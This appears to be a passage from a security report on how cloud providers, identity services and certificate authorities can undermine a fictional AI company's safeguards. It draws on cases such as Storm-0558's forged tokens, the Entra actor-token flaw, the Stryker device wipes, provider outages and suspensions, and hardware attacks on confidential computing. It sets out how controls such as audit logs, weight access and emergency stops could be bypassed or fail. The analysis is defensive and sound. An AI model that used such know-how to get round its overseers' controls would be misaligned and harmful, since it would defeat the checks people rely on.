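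In May 2026, AWS added a check that requires each approver to enter a six-digit code sent to the email address registered in IAM Identity Center (AWS, 2026). This helps if an intruder steals an approver's session, but much less if the intruder can also read the company's email, as Midnight Blizzard could at Microsoft, or change the registered address.

Amazon stores the approval teams only in its northern Virginia region, so a failure there could delay a recovery anywhere in the world. The backups stay in the original vault because the access point holds no data. If an attacker has closed the account that owns the vault, the company would be wise to finish restoring within the 90 days.

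The arrangement provides a way to rescue the backups, but it also creates a new way to read them. Two approvers who conspired with a user of the recovery account could restore a copy of everything in the vault. A company that stores model weights there should consider the risk of theft when choosing its approvers.

### One console and thousands of devices at Stryker

Server backups do little to help an employee whose laptop has been erased. On 11 March 2026 attackers disrupted the Microsoft systems of Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that day, citing an unnamed source, that the attackers appeared to have used Microsoft Intune, a service that lets administrators manage a company's computers and phones from one console. Intune can erase a device remotely, which normally safeguards data on lost or stolen laptops.

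Later reports support this. Cybersecurity Dive states that the attackers used Intune to wipe thousands of devices. CISA (2026) cites the attack in an alert, to which Microsoft and Stryker contributed, and warns of the misuse of legitimate device-management software. The number of devices is less certain: the attackers claimed more than 200,000, while SOCRadar, a security company, relays a press report, also based on an unnamed source, of nearly 80,000 in three hours. SOCRadar notes that Stryker has not publicly confirmed the full sequence of events.

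The US Justice Department links Handala, the group that claimed the attack, to Iran's intelligence ministry, and describes it as a "destructive malware attack". Stryker at first found no malware. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) later reported a malicious file that let the attackers run commands and hide their activity but could not spread. The file is compatible with the Intune reports, since attackers can hide with one tool and erase devices with another.

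Stryker had to interrupt ordering, manufacturing and shipping, and hospitals postponed some operations that needed its made-to-measure implants. The company had fully recovered by 10 April, according to *Stryker operations fully restored after cyberattack* (Whooley, 2026). Its products hosted on Amazon's and Google's clouds kept working throughout. One of them relied on Microsoft's Entra ID for logins, but Stryker has not said whether that product used the tenant that the attackers entered.

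CISA urges companies to require a second administrator's approval before anyone can wipe devices. That would stop a thief with one ordinary administrator's account. But SOCRadar also relays reports that the attackers had created a new global administrator, and intruders who can do that may also be able to create the second approver. A daily cap on wipes would limit the damage, provided that nobody inside the tenant could raise it. It would rarely interfere with normal work, because few companies need to erase more than a handful of lost laptops in a day.

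## Storm-0558 and the Entra actor-token flaw: provider keys that opened customers' accounts

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a Microsoft signing key to forge logins and read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. Two years later, the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found an unrelated flaw that could have let him act as an administrator in almost any customer's tenant.

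The fullest public account of the 2023 intrusion is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a US government panel of officials and private-sector experts, consulted 20 organisations, including Microsoft. It describes Storm-0558 as an espionage group affiliated with the Chinese state.

### How a consumer key opened business email

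Microsoft runs one login system for personal accounts, such as Hotmail, and another, Entra ID, for businesses and governments. Each has its own signing keys, and a key from the consumer system should never work for a business account.

Storm-0558 had a consumer key that Microsoft created in 2016. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021 but ran into delays. Staff rarely replaced consumer keys, which they did by hand, and stopped altogether in 2021 after a major cloud outage linked to the process. Microsoft had no automatic alert for the age of keys in use, so this one still worked when it was about seven years old.

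By itself, the key should have opened only personal accounts. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains how it came to work for business email as well:

1. In September 2018 Microsoft began publishing the verification keys for both systems in one place, because customers wanted applications that could accept both kinds of account.
2. It updated its documentation to explain which keys to accept for which accounts. But the code library it gave developers for checking tokens verified only the signature, not which system the key belonged to.
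3. In 2022 the developers of Microsoft's email systems switched to the shared list of keys. They wrongly assumed that the library made both checks, so they did not add the missing one.
4. From then on, the email systems accepted a token signed with a consumer key as proof that a business user had logged in.

The intruders could therefore write a token that named a State Department employee, sign it with the 2016 key, and open that employee's mailbox through Outlook on the web. According to the Board, this gave them access to essentially any Exchange Online mailbox.

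The intruders used the key on far fewer accounts than it could have opened. Besides the 22 organisations, Microsoft counted 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 in the United States. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon. The intruders downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, shortly before the Secretary of State visited Beijing.

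Microsoft believes the group kept its list of targets short to reduce the risk of detection. The key could also have given the group access to other applications that accept Microsoft logins, although Microsoft is confident from its logs that the intrusion affected only email. As with SolarWinds, the attackers' choices limited the damage more than any safeguard did.

### The log that exposed the intrusion

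The State Department's security staff noticed unusual access to its email on 15 June 2023. The next day they received several alerts from a rule they had written and nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule used MailItemsAccessed, a log of mailbox access. The team had worked out which applications normally read the department's mail so that they could flag anything unusual. The rule had raised false alarms before, but staff investigated and contacted Microsoft that day.

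The department had this log only because it paid for one of Microsoft's more expensive government licences. Few, if any, of the other victims had done so. The Board heard that even among organisations that had the log, few analysed it in detail, because it was so large, and that smaller ones would find doing so difficult.

CISA later imitated the attackers' method and concluded that the attackers could not have read the mail without creating log entries. The forged tokens got past the login checks but left the log intact, and the attackers did not control the State Department's rule for interpreting it.

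The Commerce Department had no such log and learned of the intrusion from Microsoft on 23 June. Microsoft first said the intruders had accessed the department's data on 21 June, but records it supplied later showed access from 6 June. Microsoft switched on the better logging for the victims it had identified, but this captured only new activity, because Microsoft had never collected the earlier entries for customers without the licence.

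The lack of records also misled investigators. Following Microsoft's early advice, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre suspected that the intruders were stealing tokens from phones, and spent two days collecting victims' devices. Microsoft didn't discover until 26 June that somebody was signing tokens with a Microsoft key. After Microsoft cancelled the key, any further attempt to use it had to be hostile, which helped the company find the other victims.

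In 2023 Microsoft made this kind of logging more widely available. The Board recommended that all cloud providers log access to customers' business data, including their own access, supply those logs at no extra charge, and keep them for at least six months. Microsoft has since set a goal of keeping security logs for at least two years and making six months of "appropriate" logs available. In November 2025 it reported that more than 72 per cent of its services fully met its standard logging format. Six months of records would have covered the whole email intrusion, but probably not the theft of the key.

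### The unexplained theft of the key

Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft, including a quantum computer that could break its encryption and an insider who copied the key when Microsoft created it. In September 2023 it published the explanation it considered most probable. In that account, the consumer signing system crashed in April 2021 and saved a crash dump, a snapshot of the failed program, which mistakenly included the key. Staff then moved the file to a less protected network, where Storm-0558 could reach it through an engineer's account.

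Soon afterwards Microsoft realised that it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It told the Board this in November 2023 but did not correct its public statement until March 2024, after the Board had asked about it repeatedly. In the correction, Microsoft kept a more general version of its explanation as the leading hypothesis: the key left the secure environment through operational errors, and the group then reached it through the engineer's account.

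Storm-0558 was inside Microsoft's corporate network in 2021. It had compromised the device of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, which Microsoft bought in 2020, and Microsoft then gave the engineer a corporate login without noticing the compromise. But Microsoft has no direct evidence that this intrusion led to the theft of the key.

It found no sign of a malicious insider and considers one unlikely. That may well be right, since the same outside group used the key two years later, but the missing logs would also have been the best evidence for ruling out an insider. When the Board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how or when the key was stolen, and nobody had established whether the group took other keys. The Board recommended that providers log every access to such keys and keep the logs for at least two years after each key expires.

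### The Board's findings and Microsoft's changes

The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It listed a series of avoidable errors and criticised the company for leaving its inaccurate explanation uncorrected for six months. Its comparison with other large providers is perhaps the most persuasive part of its case, because those providers were already using better designs.

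Google rebuilt its login system after a 2009 attack by a group linked to Storm-0558. Where possible, it now records every token it issues and checks incoming tokens against that record. Amazon signs each request so that anyone who intercepts it cannot use it to authorise a different action. Oracle requires each customer's tenancy to have its own pair of keys.

The table compares four of the weaknesses with the Board's recommendations and the progress that Microsoft has reported since.

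| Weakness in 2023 | The Board's recommendation | Progress reported by Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Staff replaced consumer keys by hand, then stopped | Frequent automatic replacement, for example every month | Automatic replacement, announced in September 2024 |
| The email service accepted tokens that Microsoft had not issued | A record of issued tokens, checked whenever someone uses one | "High coverage for critical tokens" (November 2025) |
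| One key signed tokens for all consumer accounts | Separate keys for different customers | Narrower keys for "many key types" (November 2025) |
| Microsoft's services used various libraries to check tokens | The same library for every service | Standard libraries check more than 94 per cent of Entra tokens within Microsoft (November 2025) |

Either of the first two measures would probably have stopped Storm-0558. The seven-year-old key would have expired, and a forged token would have had no matching record. The Board acknowledges, though, that a record of issued tokens can't protect other companies' applications that accept Microsoft logins. Separate keys would have limited each stolen key to far fewer accounts, but would not have prevented the theft.

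Microsoft began its security overhaul, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, before the Board reported. In September 2024 it announced that hardware security modules now generated, stored and replaced the token-signing keys for both login systems, according to TechTarget. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that the company then moved the consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines, which encrypt their memory to keep the operators of the underlying computers from reading it. By November 2025 Microsoft had also moved about 95 per cent of the machines that sign Entra tokens.

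These changes make it much harder to copy a key. They do less against someone who takes over the signing service, because a hardware module signs whatever an authorised service submits. Such an intruder, or an employee with the same access, could make tokens only while that access lasted, whereas someone with a copied key can make them anywhere.

Microsoft also cannot be sure that its changes block the method the thieves used. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Secures MSA Signing* (2025) quotes Microsoft's security chief, Charlie Bell, saying that the changes help against the methods "that we suspect the actor used".

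Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) says three of the initiative's objectives had reached their target, three were nearly complete and twelve had made significant progress. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) says the company had isolated 98.7 per cent of credentials that could cross security boundaries. Microsoft made all these measurements itself. The Board had recommended that CISA check providers' practices every year and publish the results, which would give customers more reliable evidence.

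### An internal token that worked in other tenants

Mollema's *One Token to rule them all*, published in September 2025, describes a flaw he had found that July. It involved actor tokens, which Microsoft's services use with one another to act on a user's behalf. For example, when an administrator creates certain groups through Exchange, Exchange uses an actor token to make the change in Entra ID.

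Such a request carried a signed actor token, which showed that it came from a service like Exchange. The service wrapped this token in a second, unsigned one that named the user. With one actor token, the service could name any user for 24 hours without going back to the login system. Nobody could cancel the token during that time, and a customer's rules about where and how its users may log in did not apply.

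This was already a lot of power within one tenant, and the flaw extended it to the others. Azure AD Graph, an old interface for managing Entra ID, did not properly check that an actor token came from the tenant where it was used. Mollema obtained an actor token in his own test tenant and wrote a different tenant's identifier in the unsigned part. He expected a refusal, but the interface reported that it could not find the user. When he gave it the number of a user who existed there, it returned the data he requested.

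Tenant identifiers are public, and an attacker could have guessed a user number because Microsoft had assigned them in sequence. Guest accounts, which let users from one tenant work in another, also revealed these numbers. Mollema estimated that by following these guest links, an attacker could within minutes have gathered the information needed to enter most of the world's tenants. Microsoft's own tenant would probably have been among the first, because its consultants are often guests in customers' tenants.

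An attacker could have posed as a global administrator and used all of that role's powers. If the fictional AI company had used Microsoft's cloud, the attacker could have reached all four of its safeguards.

### Evidence of misuse and Microsoft's repair

Mollema tested the individual steps only in tenants he was authorised to use, and did not test how quickly an attack would spread. His estimate of its reach is therefore an inference, though a well-supported one. He could not test Microsoft's separate national clouds, but he thinks an attack from the public cloud would probably have failed there because they have their own signing keys, which illustrates the benefit of separating keys.

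Requesting an actor token created no log entry, and the old interface did not log individual requests. An attacker could therefore have read users' personal details, security settings and the recovery keys for encrypted laptops without leaving any record in the victim's tenant.

The attacker's changes usually appeared in the audit log, but under the name of the administrator being impersonated. The entry also showed the display name of a service such as Exchange. Mollema and two other researchers used this odd combination to write a search that customers can run to find suspicious changes. The search cannot detect an attacker who only read data.

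Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft fixed it worldwide three days later. In August, Microsoft also stopped customers' tenants from obtaining actor tokens for the old interface the way he had. It was already retiring the interface, and extended access ended on 31 August, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft patch of widespread Entra ID authentication flaw disclosed*. The flaw received the identifier CVE-2025-55241 and the maximum severity score of 10.0. Microsoft told customers in *CVE-2025-55241 Azure Entra Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* that it had fully mitigated the problem and they did not need to act.

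Mollema also reports that Microsoft found no abuse of the flaw in its internal records. No public evidence contradicts this, but customers cannot check whether anyone used the flaw to read their data. The State Department could detect Storm-0558 because it had a log of mailbox access, but customers had no equivalent log of reads made through this flaw.

Practical 365's *Death by Token* criticises Microsoft for failing to notice the flaw at any point in its security overhaul. The criticism is fair, and it also suggests some caution about measuring progress in percentages. Even if standard libraries check 94 per cent of tokens, one neglected interface among the rest could still put every tenant at risk.

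### What customers could not change

Customers can reduce the number of administrators, require hardware keys and restrict where people log in from, but Microsoft still decides which tokens are valid, and their tenants have to accept them. Mollema states that no setting could have protected a tenant from the actor-token flaw. After the 2023 breach, the FBI told Congressman Bacon that he had done nothing wrong. Only Microsoft could cancel the stolen key and fix the email systems, whereas the SolarWinds victims could at least replace their own signing keys.

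Like the shared administrator role in the earlier calculation, the provider's authority sets a minimum chance of total failure, but the customer has no control over it. Keeping backups or logs in a second Microsoft tenant is a sensible precaution against a company's own administrators, but that tenant would have been vulnerable to the same actor-token attack.

The two cases differ in who could have misused this authority from the inside. Anyone at Microsoft who could copy or use the signing key could have misused it, and customers did not choose these people and cannot name them. Exploiting the actor-token flaw required no position at Microsoft, since Mollema started with an ordinary tenant of his own.

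Researchers and attackers have continued to find flaws in Microsoft's login service. Petri's *Microsoft Fixes Entra ID Flaw that Could Allow Remote Code Execution* describes one from August 2026, also rated 10.0. It could have let an outsider run code on the service without logging in. Microsoft fixed it and reported no confirmed exploitation.

In November 2026 attackers did exploit a weakness in Entra Connect Health, a part of the service. Reyes (2026), in *Entra Connect Health flaw exploited to read tenant metadata*, reports that Microsoft fixed it on 19 November and that customers did not need to act. The attackers obtained information about tenants and administrators' email addresses, which is far less than control of an account. But Okunytė (2026), in *Microsoft admits hackers accessed customers' private data*, warns that the affected organisations now face a greater risk of phishing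 because the attackers know which employees to target.

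## What a cloud provider can do to its customers' safeguards

A cloud provider controls which login tokens are valid. It also owns the machines, runs the software that divides them among customers, keeps most of the logs and can close an account. If an AI company gave each of its safeguards a different administrator but ran them all in one cloud, the provider would still have authority over every safeguard.

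### The provider's powers, layer by layer

Most customers rent virtual machines, which are software imitations of computers. Several can share one physical server. A program underneath, called a hypervisor, presents imitation hardware to each virtual machine and manages how it runs (Ward and Barker, 2013, *A Cloud Computing Survey*). The provider controls the hypervisor.

The table describes an ordinary cloud service, without the extra protections discussed later.

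| Layer | What the provider can do | What the customer can see or refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Decide who enters the building, attach devices, copy or remove disks | Usually only outside auditors' reports |
| Virtual machines | Stop, move or copy a machine, and in many designs read its memory | Can notice a restart, but probably not a copy |
| Login service | Decide which tokens count as valid | Can see the logins that the provider records, and can put its own check in front of its applications |
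| Encryption keys | Use any key that it holds for the customer | Can see recorded uses, and can refuse only if it holds the key elsewhere |
| Logs | Decide what the service records and how long it keeps the records | Can copy logs elsewhere, but cannot recover events that nobody recorded |
| Account recovery | Restore access to whomever it accepts as the owner | Can keep its contact details current, but rarely has a veto |
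| Suspension | Turn off one service or the whole account | Can appeal as far as the contract allows, and can keep copies elsewhere |

Providers offer customers some control over when the provider's staff can access customer data. With Microsoft's Customer Lockbox, a support engineer who needs to open a customer's data must first get the customer's approval, though Microsoft's documentation lists exceptions for some emergencies and for legal demands. Google sells a similar service, Access Approval. Amazon states that its current servers give its staff no way to log in to the host machine or read customer data in memory.

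These controls are useful against a bribed or curious engineer but weaker against a decision by the provider itself, because the provider writes and updates the software that enforces them.

### Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025

*Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), by Google customer Ventrata, reproduces Google's incident report, which traces the outage to a program called Service Control. Customers' software sends requests to Google's services through interfaces called APIs, and Service Control checks that each request is authorised and within the customer's quota.

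On 29 May Google added a new quota check to Service Control. It installed the check one region at a time, so that a fault would show up before it reached everyone. But the faulty code ran only for a certain kind of policy, and none existed yet, so the check was installed in every region without revealing the fault. On 12 June, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy with blank fields entered the database, which copied it around the world within seconds. The new code could not handle blank fields, so Service Control crashed in every region, restarted, and crashed again.

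Google had separated its regions and staggered its software updates, but the policy data was a coupling factor that still connected them all.

Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and switched off the new check everywhere within 40 minutes. One of the largest regions took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover, because so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database. Google's public status page also depended on the failed systems, so its first notice came about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers also ran their monitoring in Google Cloud and lost it during the outage.

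Existing virtual machines were disrupted less. According to BTW Media, Google reported that the fault did not directly affect infrastructure that customers were already using. Customers had problems when they tried to make changes.

Accounts differ on what happened to permissions. ThousandEyes, a company that monitors internet services, reports in *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025) that Spotify returned a steady stream of "unauthorised" errors without asking users to log in again. It concludes that Google could still recognise users but could not determine what they were allowed to do. Huston and Zhang write in *The Internet Runs on Names* (2026) that Google's access management service "stopped issuing tokens".

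Google's report doesn't mention a failure to issue tokens, and it says the blank fields were part of a quota policy, not a list of permissions. ThousandEyes observed the errors from outside, so its description of Google's internal systems is partly inference. The simplest reading is that permissions remained intact but the program that had to approve each request kept crashing.

### How the outage spread to Cloudflare

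Cloudflare's staff noticed failures about seven minutes after the faulty policy entered Google's database. *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* (Hartman and Desai, 2025) explains that many Cloudflare products keep their settings and login information in a data store called Workers KV. The store runs in every Cloudflare location, but its central copy depended on an outside cloud provider, which Huston and Zhang identify as Google. About 90 per cent of requests to the store failed, and the disruption lasted roughly two and a half hours.

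The damage extended to several kinds of safeguard. Cloudflare Access, which checks users before they reach a company's internal systems, refused every login that relied on a user's identity. Cloudflare also failed to save the logs of commands typed in remote sessions that administrators already had open on servers, so anyone in such a session could have worked unrecorded. An emergency override for disconnecting WARP, Cloudflare's app for routing employees' traffic through its network, stopped working. So did the service that builds customers' new software, and every request to the AI models that Cloudflare hosts failed.

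Access limits, logs, software releases and an emergency control had therefore all failed together, though nobody had attacked the system or misused an administrator role. Each product had its own code and probably its own engineers, but their settings were stored in the same place. A review of who could change those settings would have missed this.

Logins that did not need the stored identities kept working, including those by programs that presented their own credentials and by users admitted based on their network address. Customers could also still manage Cloudflare through its API, although most could not use its web dashboard.

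### Amazon's outage of October 2025

Four months later, a fault at Amazon affected logins more directly. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes two copies of a program that updated the addresses of DynamoDB, a database service, in northern Virginia. One copy was running late and replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. The other then deleted the old set as out of date, which left no addresses. Software that needed the database, including much of Amazon's own, could not find it.

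The fault began shortly before midnight Pacific time on 19 October. For about an hour and a half, many customers could not log in to Amazon's console with ordinary accounts. Customers who had set up Amazon's single sign-on service in Virginia could not log in through it. The service that issues temporary credentials to programs had errors over much the same period, and again for 88 minutes the next morning. Virtual machines already running stayed up.

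Some of the login problems went beyond Virginia. Customers who used the root login, or certain connections to their own identity providers, got errors when they tried to open the console in other regions. A company with all its servers in Frankfurt could therefore have been unable to manage them that night. Redshift, a data analysis service, could not accept one common type of login in any region, because a defect made it look up users' groups in Virginia. Customers who had created separate accounts inside Redshift were unaffected.

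Customers also could not open a support case for almost three hours. The support site moved to another region as planned, but a system that held account details was returning invalid data, which caused the site to lock out legitimate users. Amazon had designed the site to bypass that system if it failed to respond, but had not planned for it to return invalid data.

### Denying or allowing access when a check fails

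When a system cannot complete a check on a user, it can either refuse the request (failing closed) or allow it (failing open). Failing closed keeps unauthorized users out, but a fault in the login service then locks out everyone, including the people who need to fix it. Failing open keeps the service running, but it lets an attacker get in by breaking the check.

After its June outage, Google decided that Service Control should fail open when one of its checks breaks. This seems right for quotas, where the worst result is that a customer uses too much for an hour. Failing open would be dangerous for a check on who may read a file. Google did not specify in its published plan which checks would fail open.

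Cloudflare made different choices for different products. Access is designed to fail closed, which is why it refused logins. For Turnstile, a tool that websites use to block automated visitors, Cloudflare switched off some of the checks so that real visitors could get through. While they were off, someone could use a valid Turnstile token more than once. Over an hour into the outage, engineers began working out how its Gateway product could run without some of its rules about users' identities. A company would do better to decide in advance, when nobody is under pressure to restore service, which rules can lapse.

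At the fictional AI company, new requests to read the weights should fail closed, because a delay of a few hours does little harm compared with a theft. The serving program can keep using the copy it has already loaded. If the audit log is unavailable, the company could block administrators' changes or record them on a separate machine until the log is back.

The emergency stop, by contrast, needs to work when the login service is down. If staff have to log in through the failed service to use it, nobody can shut the model down. An intruder who already has a working session could also keep using it while the defenders are locked out. Many organisations therefore keep an emergency account outside single sign-on, with its credentials in a safe and an alarm on its use. If that account could only stop the model, a thief who stole its credentials could cause an outage but not copy the weights.

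### Suspension as a check on abuse

A provider can also shut a customer out deliberately. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit, Unit 8200, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls collected through mass surveillance. On 25 September Microsoft's president told employees that the company had disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry (Smith, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*).

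Microsoft's terms prohibit the use of its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. To find out whether the unit had broken them, the company examined its own financial records, documents and messages. It did not open the customer's files, because it had promised customers not to do so in this kind of investigation. The records showed that the unit had used storage in the Netherlands as well as AI services, which supported parts of The Guardian's report. Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

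Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* adds that the ministry had a chance to show that its use was within the rules. Microsoft suspended only some services and continued to supply others, including help with defending Israel's networks.

Critics thought Microsoft had done too little. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* points out that nobody examined the contents of the military data. EFF (2026), an American digital rights group, joined Amnesty International and others in asking Microsoft to publish its findings and suspend business relationships tied to serious human rights abuses. An Israeli security official quoted in The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* (2026) objected that the decision was unilateral.

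The suspension may have had little effect on the surveillance. The unit appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud, according to Guardian reporting excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. A customer with enough warning and another willing provider can move its data and continue its work after a suspension.

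But some material may have been left behind. The Yeshiva World reported in October 2026 that Israel's domestic security service, the Shin Bet, had told the FBI that Microsoft's block kept it from reaching the original recordings of a suspect's calls from 7 October 2023. US prosecutors were relying on copies of six recordings, and the defendant was challenging their authenticity. This is a single news report of a court filing, and it mentions no ruling. If the report is accurate, Microsoft's measure against surveillance also cut off evidence about a deadly attack.

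### Suspension as a threat to a customer

The International Criminal Court is a disputed example. In February 2025 the US government sanctioned the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan. The Associated Press reported in May, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection. Both versions could be true if the court kept its service while one person lost an account. The public statements do not make clear whether Microsoft closed the account or the court did so under pressure.

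Khan lost the mailbox either way, but the difference matters for other customers, because a company that makes such decisions jointly with its provider has at least a chance to export its data first. The German newspaper Handelsblatt reported later in 2025 that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source alternative.

A cloud provider's power to suspend an account is one of the few controls over an AI company that does not depend on the company's own administrators. If the company's chief executive ordered staff to disable the deployment gate and the audit log, the provider could still stop the model. But the provider could also shut down a well-run service, along with its logs and emergency controls, because of a mistaken fraud alert, a commercial dispute or a government order. Railway, a large customer, suddenly lost access when Google blocked its account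 in May 2026. A notice period reduces that danger but also gives an abusive customer time to move, as Unit 8200 apparently did. Suspending particular services while letting the customer read its logs and backups seems a better compromise than closing the whole account.

### Encryption keys outside the cloud

Providers usually encrypt stored data with keys that they hold themselves. This protects against someone who steals a disk, but not against the provider. Google and Amazon also let customers keep a controlling key in a separate key manager, which the customer or another company runs outside the cloud. Reading a file then works roughly as follows:

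1. The cloud service has encrypted the file with a data key, and stores that key only in encrypted form.
2. When a program asks for the file, the service sends the encrypted data key to the outside key manager.
3. The key manager records the request and either decrypts the data key or refuses.
4. If it agrees, the service uses the data key to decrypt the file in the provider's own computers.

The customer can refuse new requests and has a record that the provider cannot edit. After step 4, however, the readable file is in the provider's memory, and refusing later requests does not remove it. Google can send a reason with each request, such as the customer's own access or a support case, but the key manager cannot verify it.

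An external key manager adds another system that controls access to the customer's files. If it fails, or the controlling key is lost, every file becomes unreadable. Its administrators should not log in through the same identity provider as the cloud's administrators, because one stolen account could then control both. External keys do not protect a customer whose account is suspended, because the customer still needs the provider to hand over the encrypted files.

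### Confidential computing and its limits

Confidential computing addresses the weakness at step 4. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that stays inside the chip, so the hypervisor and the provider's staff can read only encrypted data. The processor can also prove which code it is running, which is called attestation. It calculates a fingerprint of the software as the software loads, then signs the fingerprint with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified.

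A customer can combine this with an external key. The key manager compares the signed fingerprint with the expected one and releases the data key only if they match. If someone at the provider replaced the model's serving program with one that also copied the weights, the fingerprint would change and the key manager would withhold the key.

The customer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which designs the protection and certifies the signing keys. The customer also has to trust the software's developers, who may have left a flaw that attestation will not reveal, because a flawed program still has a valid fingerprint. If the customer's ordinary cloud administrator maintains the list of acceptable fingerprints, that administrator can approve a malicious program. If the provider runs the service that checks attestations, the customer is trusting the provider again, and the provider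 can switch the machine off in any case.

In autumn 2025 researchers published three attacks that let someone with physical access to a server defeat the protection. Each used a small circuit board placed between the processor and its memory chips. Battering RAM, from a team led by KU Leuven in Belgium, used a board that cost about $50 to build and worked against Intel and AMD processors with an older type of memory. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, used a similar method to extract an Intel attestation key. TEE.fail, from largely the same group as WireTap, extended the work to newer memory with equipment that cost less than $1,000. It could forge attestations and make an Nvidia AI chip appear protected when it was not.

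Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to resist such physical attacks. Nvidia recommended physical security measures to reduce the risk. These replies are consistent with what the manufacturers had promised. But customers often buy confidential computing because they don't want to depend on the provider's staff, who can open the servers. The protection remains much stronger against a remote intruder or an administrator who works only through software.

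A forged attestation could also come from outside the provider's buildings. An attacker could buy a server, take as long as necessary to extract its key, and use the key to forge attestations for an unprotected machine. Customers would be safer if they accepted attestations only from chips the provider had registered as its own, but they would then depend on the provider's register.

### Two providers

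Cloudflare used to protect its Workers KV store against the failure of a single cloud provider. From 2018, the store wrote every item to two outside providers and read from whichever responded first, so it kept working when one failed (Robinson and Trautmann, 2025, *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance*).

Cloudflare found it difficult to keep the two copies consistent, and the providers had different limits, faults and procedures. In early 2025 it moved to one provider until it could build its own storage, knowing that this was riskier. The outage came before the new storage was ready, and Cloudflare could not simply return to the old arrangement because it had dismantled the equipment and the code no longer worked properly.

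The rebuilt store keeps one copy on Cloudflare's own machines and another with an outside provider. It reports success as soon as either copy is saved, then repairs the other in the background. If a deletion reached only one copy, the repair process would treat the missing item as an error and restore it, so Cloudflare replaces a deleted item with a dated marker in both places before removing it. A company that kept its access rules in two clouds would face the same problem, and a cancelled permission might briefly work again.

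Keeping two copies also offers little protection against someone who controls the program that writes to both. Cloudflare's design protects against the loss of a provider, but a malicious instruction to delete would reach both copies, just as a legitimate one would. Cloudflare eventually intends to stop using the outside provider, which would end its own dependence on another company's cloud but leave its customers dependent on Cloudflare alone.

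### Sovereign clouds

Some governments and companies want a cloud that a foreign authority cannot read or switch off. Providers market several arrangements as "sovereign" clouds. Amazon opened one in Germany in January 2026, with separate login and billing systems and staff who live in the European Union. In France, local companies run versions of American services. S3NS, owned by the defence company Thales, uses Google's technology, and Bleu, owned by Orange and Capgemini, uses Microsoft's.

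| Arrangement | What it separates | What the parts still share |
|---|---|---|
| Two regions of one provider | Buildings, power and most equipment | The provider, its login service and any data it copies worldwide |
| Two providers with one single sign-on | Hardware, provider staff and suspension decisions | The identity provider and its administrators |
| A sovereign cloud owned by a foreign provider | Local staff, logins and billing | The parent company and its software |
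| A sovereign cloud with local owners and foreign software | Ownership, staff and local control of accounts | The software supplier and its updates |

Local staff and a separate login system would have helped against a fault like Amazon's in Virginia, but they do less against a legal order to the parent company. In June 2025 a Microsoft France executive, Anton Carniaux, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that Microsoft would never give French citizens' data to US authorities without France's agreement. He added that this had not happened.

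Local ownership makes such an order harder to enforce because the foreign supplier does not run the machines, but the operator still needs the supplier's updates. A tampered update with a genuine signature could reach a sovereign cloud, just as tampered Orion updates reached SolarWinds' customers. An operator that refused all updates would soon be running software with known flaws.

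## DigiNotar and Certificate Transparency: making issued authority public

Customers reach every cloud service, sovereign or not, over connections that depend on certificate authorities (CAs), the organisations that vouch for websites' identities. In 2011 an intruder took over a Dutch CA called DigiNotar and issued false certificates for Google and dozens of other names. The breach helped prompt Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs in which anyone can look up the certificates CAs have issued.

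### How a website proves its identity

A browser that connects to a bank must check that the server belongs to the bank. The server sends a certificate, a small file that links the site's name to a verification key. The server also proves that it holds the matching secret key. A certificate authority (CA) signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the name.

Browsers and operating systems come with a list of trusted CAs, called a root store. A CA uses its root key to sign certificates for its own intermediate keys, and uses those keys to sign certificates for websites. The browser follows the chain of signatures from the site's certificate and accepts the certificate if the chain ends at a root in the store.

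This check does not depend on which CA the bank chose, so the browser will accept a certificate in the bank's name from almost any other CA. Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, counts 43 organisations with CAs in Chrome's programme. Suppose, for illustration, that each has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a serious breach in a given year. The chance that at least one is seriously breached is then 1 − 0.999⁴³, or about 4.2 per cent, and the bank cannot reduce it by choosing a better supplier.

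### Eight servers in one Windows domain

DigiNotar issued certificates for websites, Dutch government services, and electronic signatures with the same legal force as handwritten ones. It ran its certificate authorities on eight servers in a physically secure room. The servers' network segment had no direct internet connection, and a hardware security module held the signing keys.

Fox-IT, the security company that investigated the breach, traces the intruder's route in its final report, *Black Tulip* (2012). The intruder broke into DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June 2011, moved to the office network, and reached the secure part of the network on 1 July by routing connections through machines they already controlled. They issued their first false certificate on 10 July. By the end they had compromised all eight CA servers.

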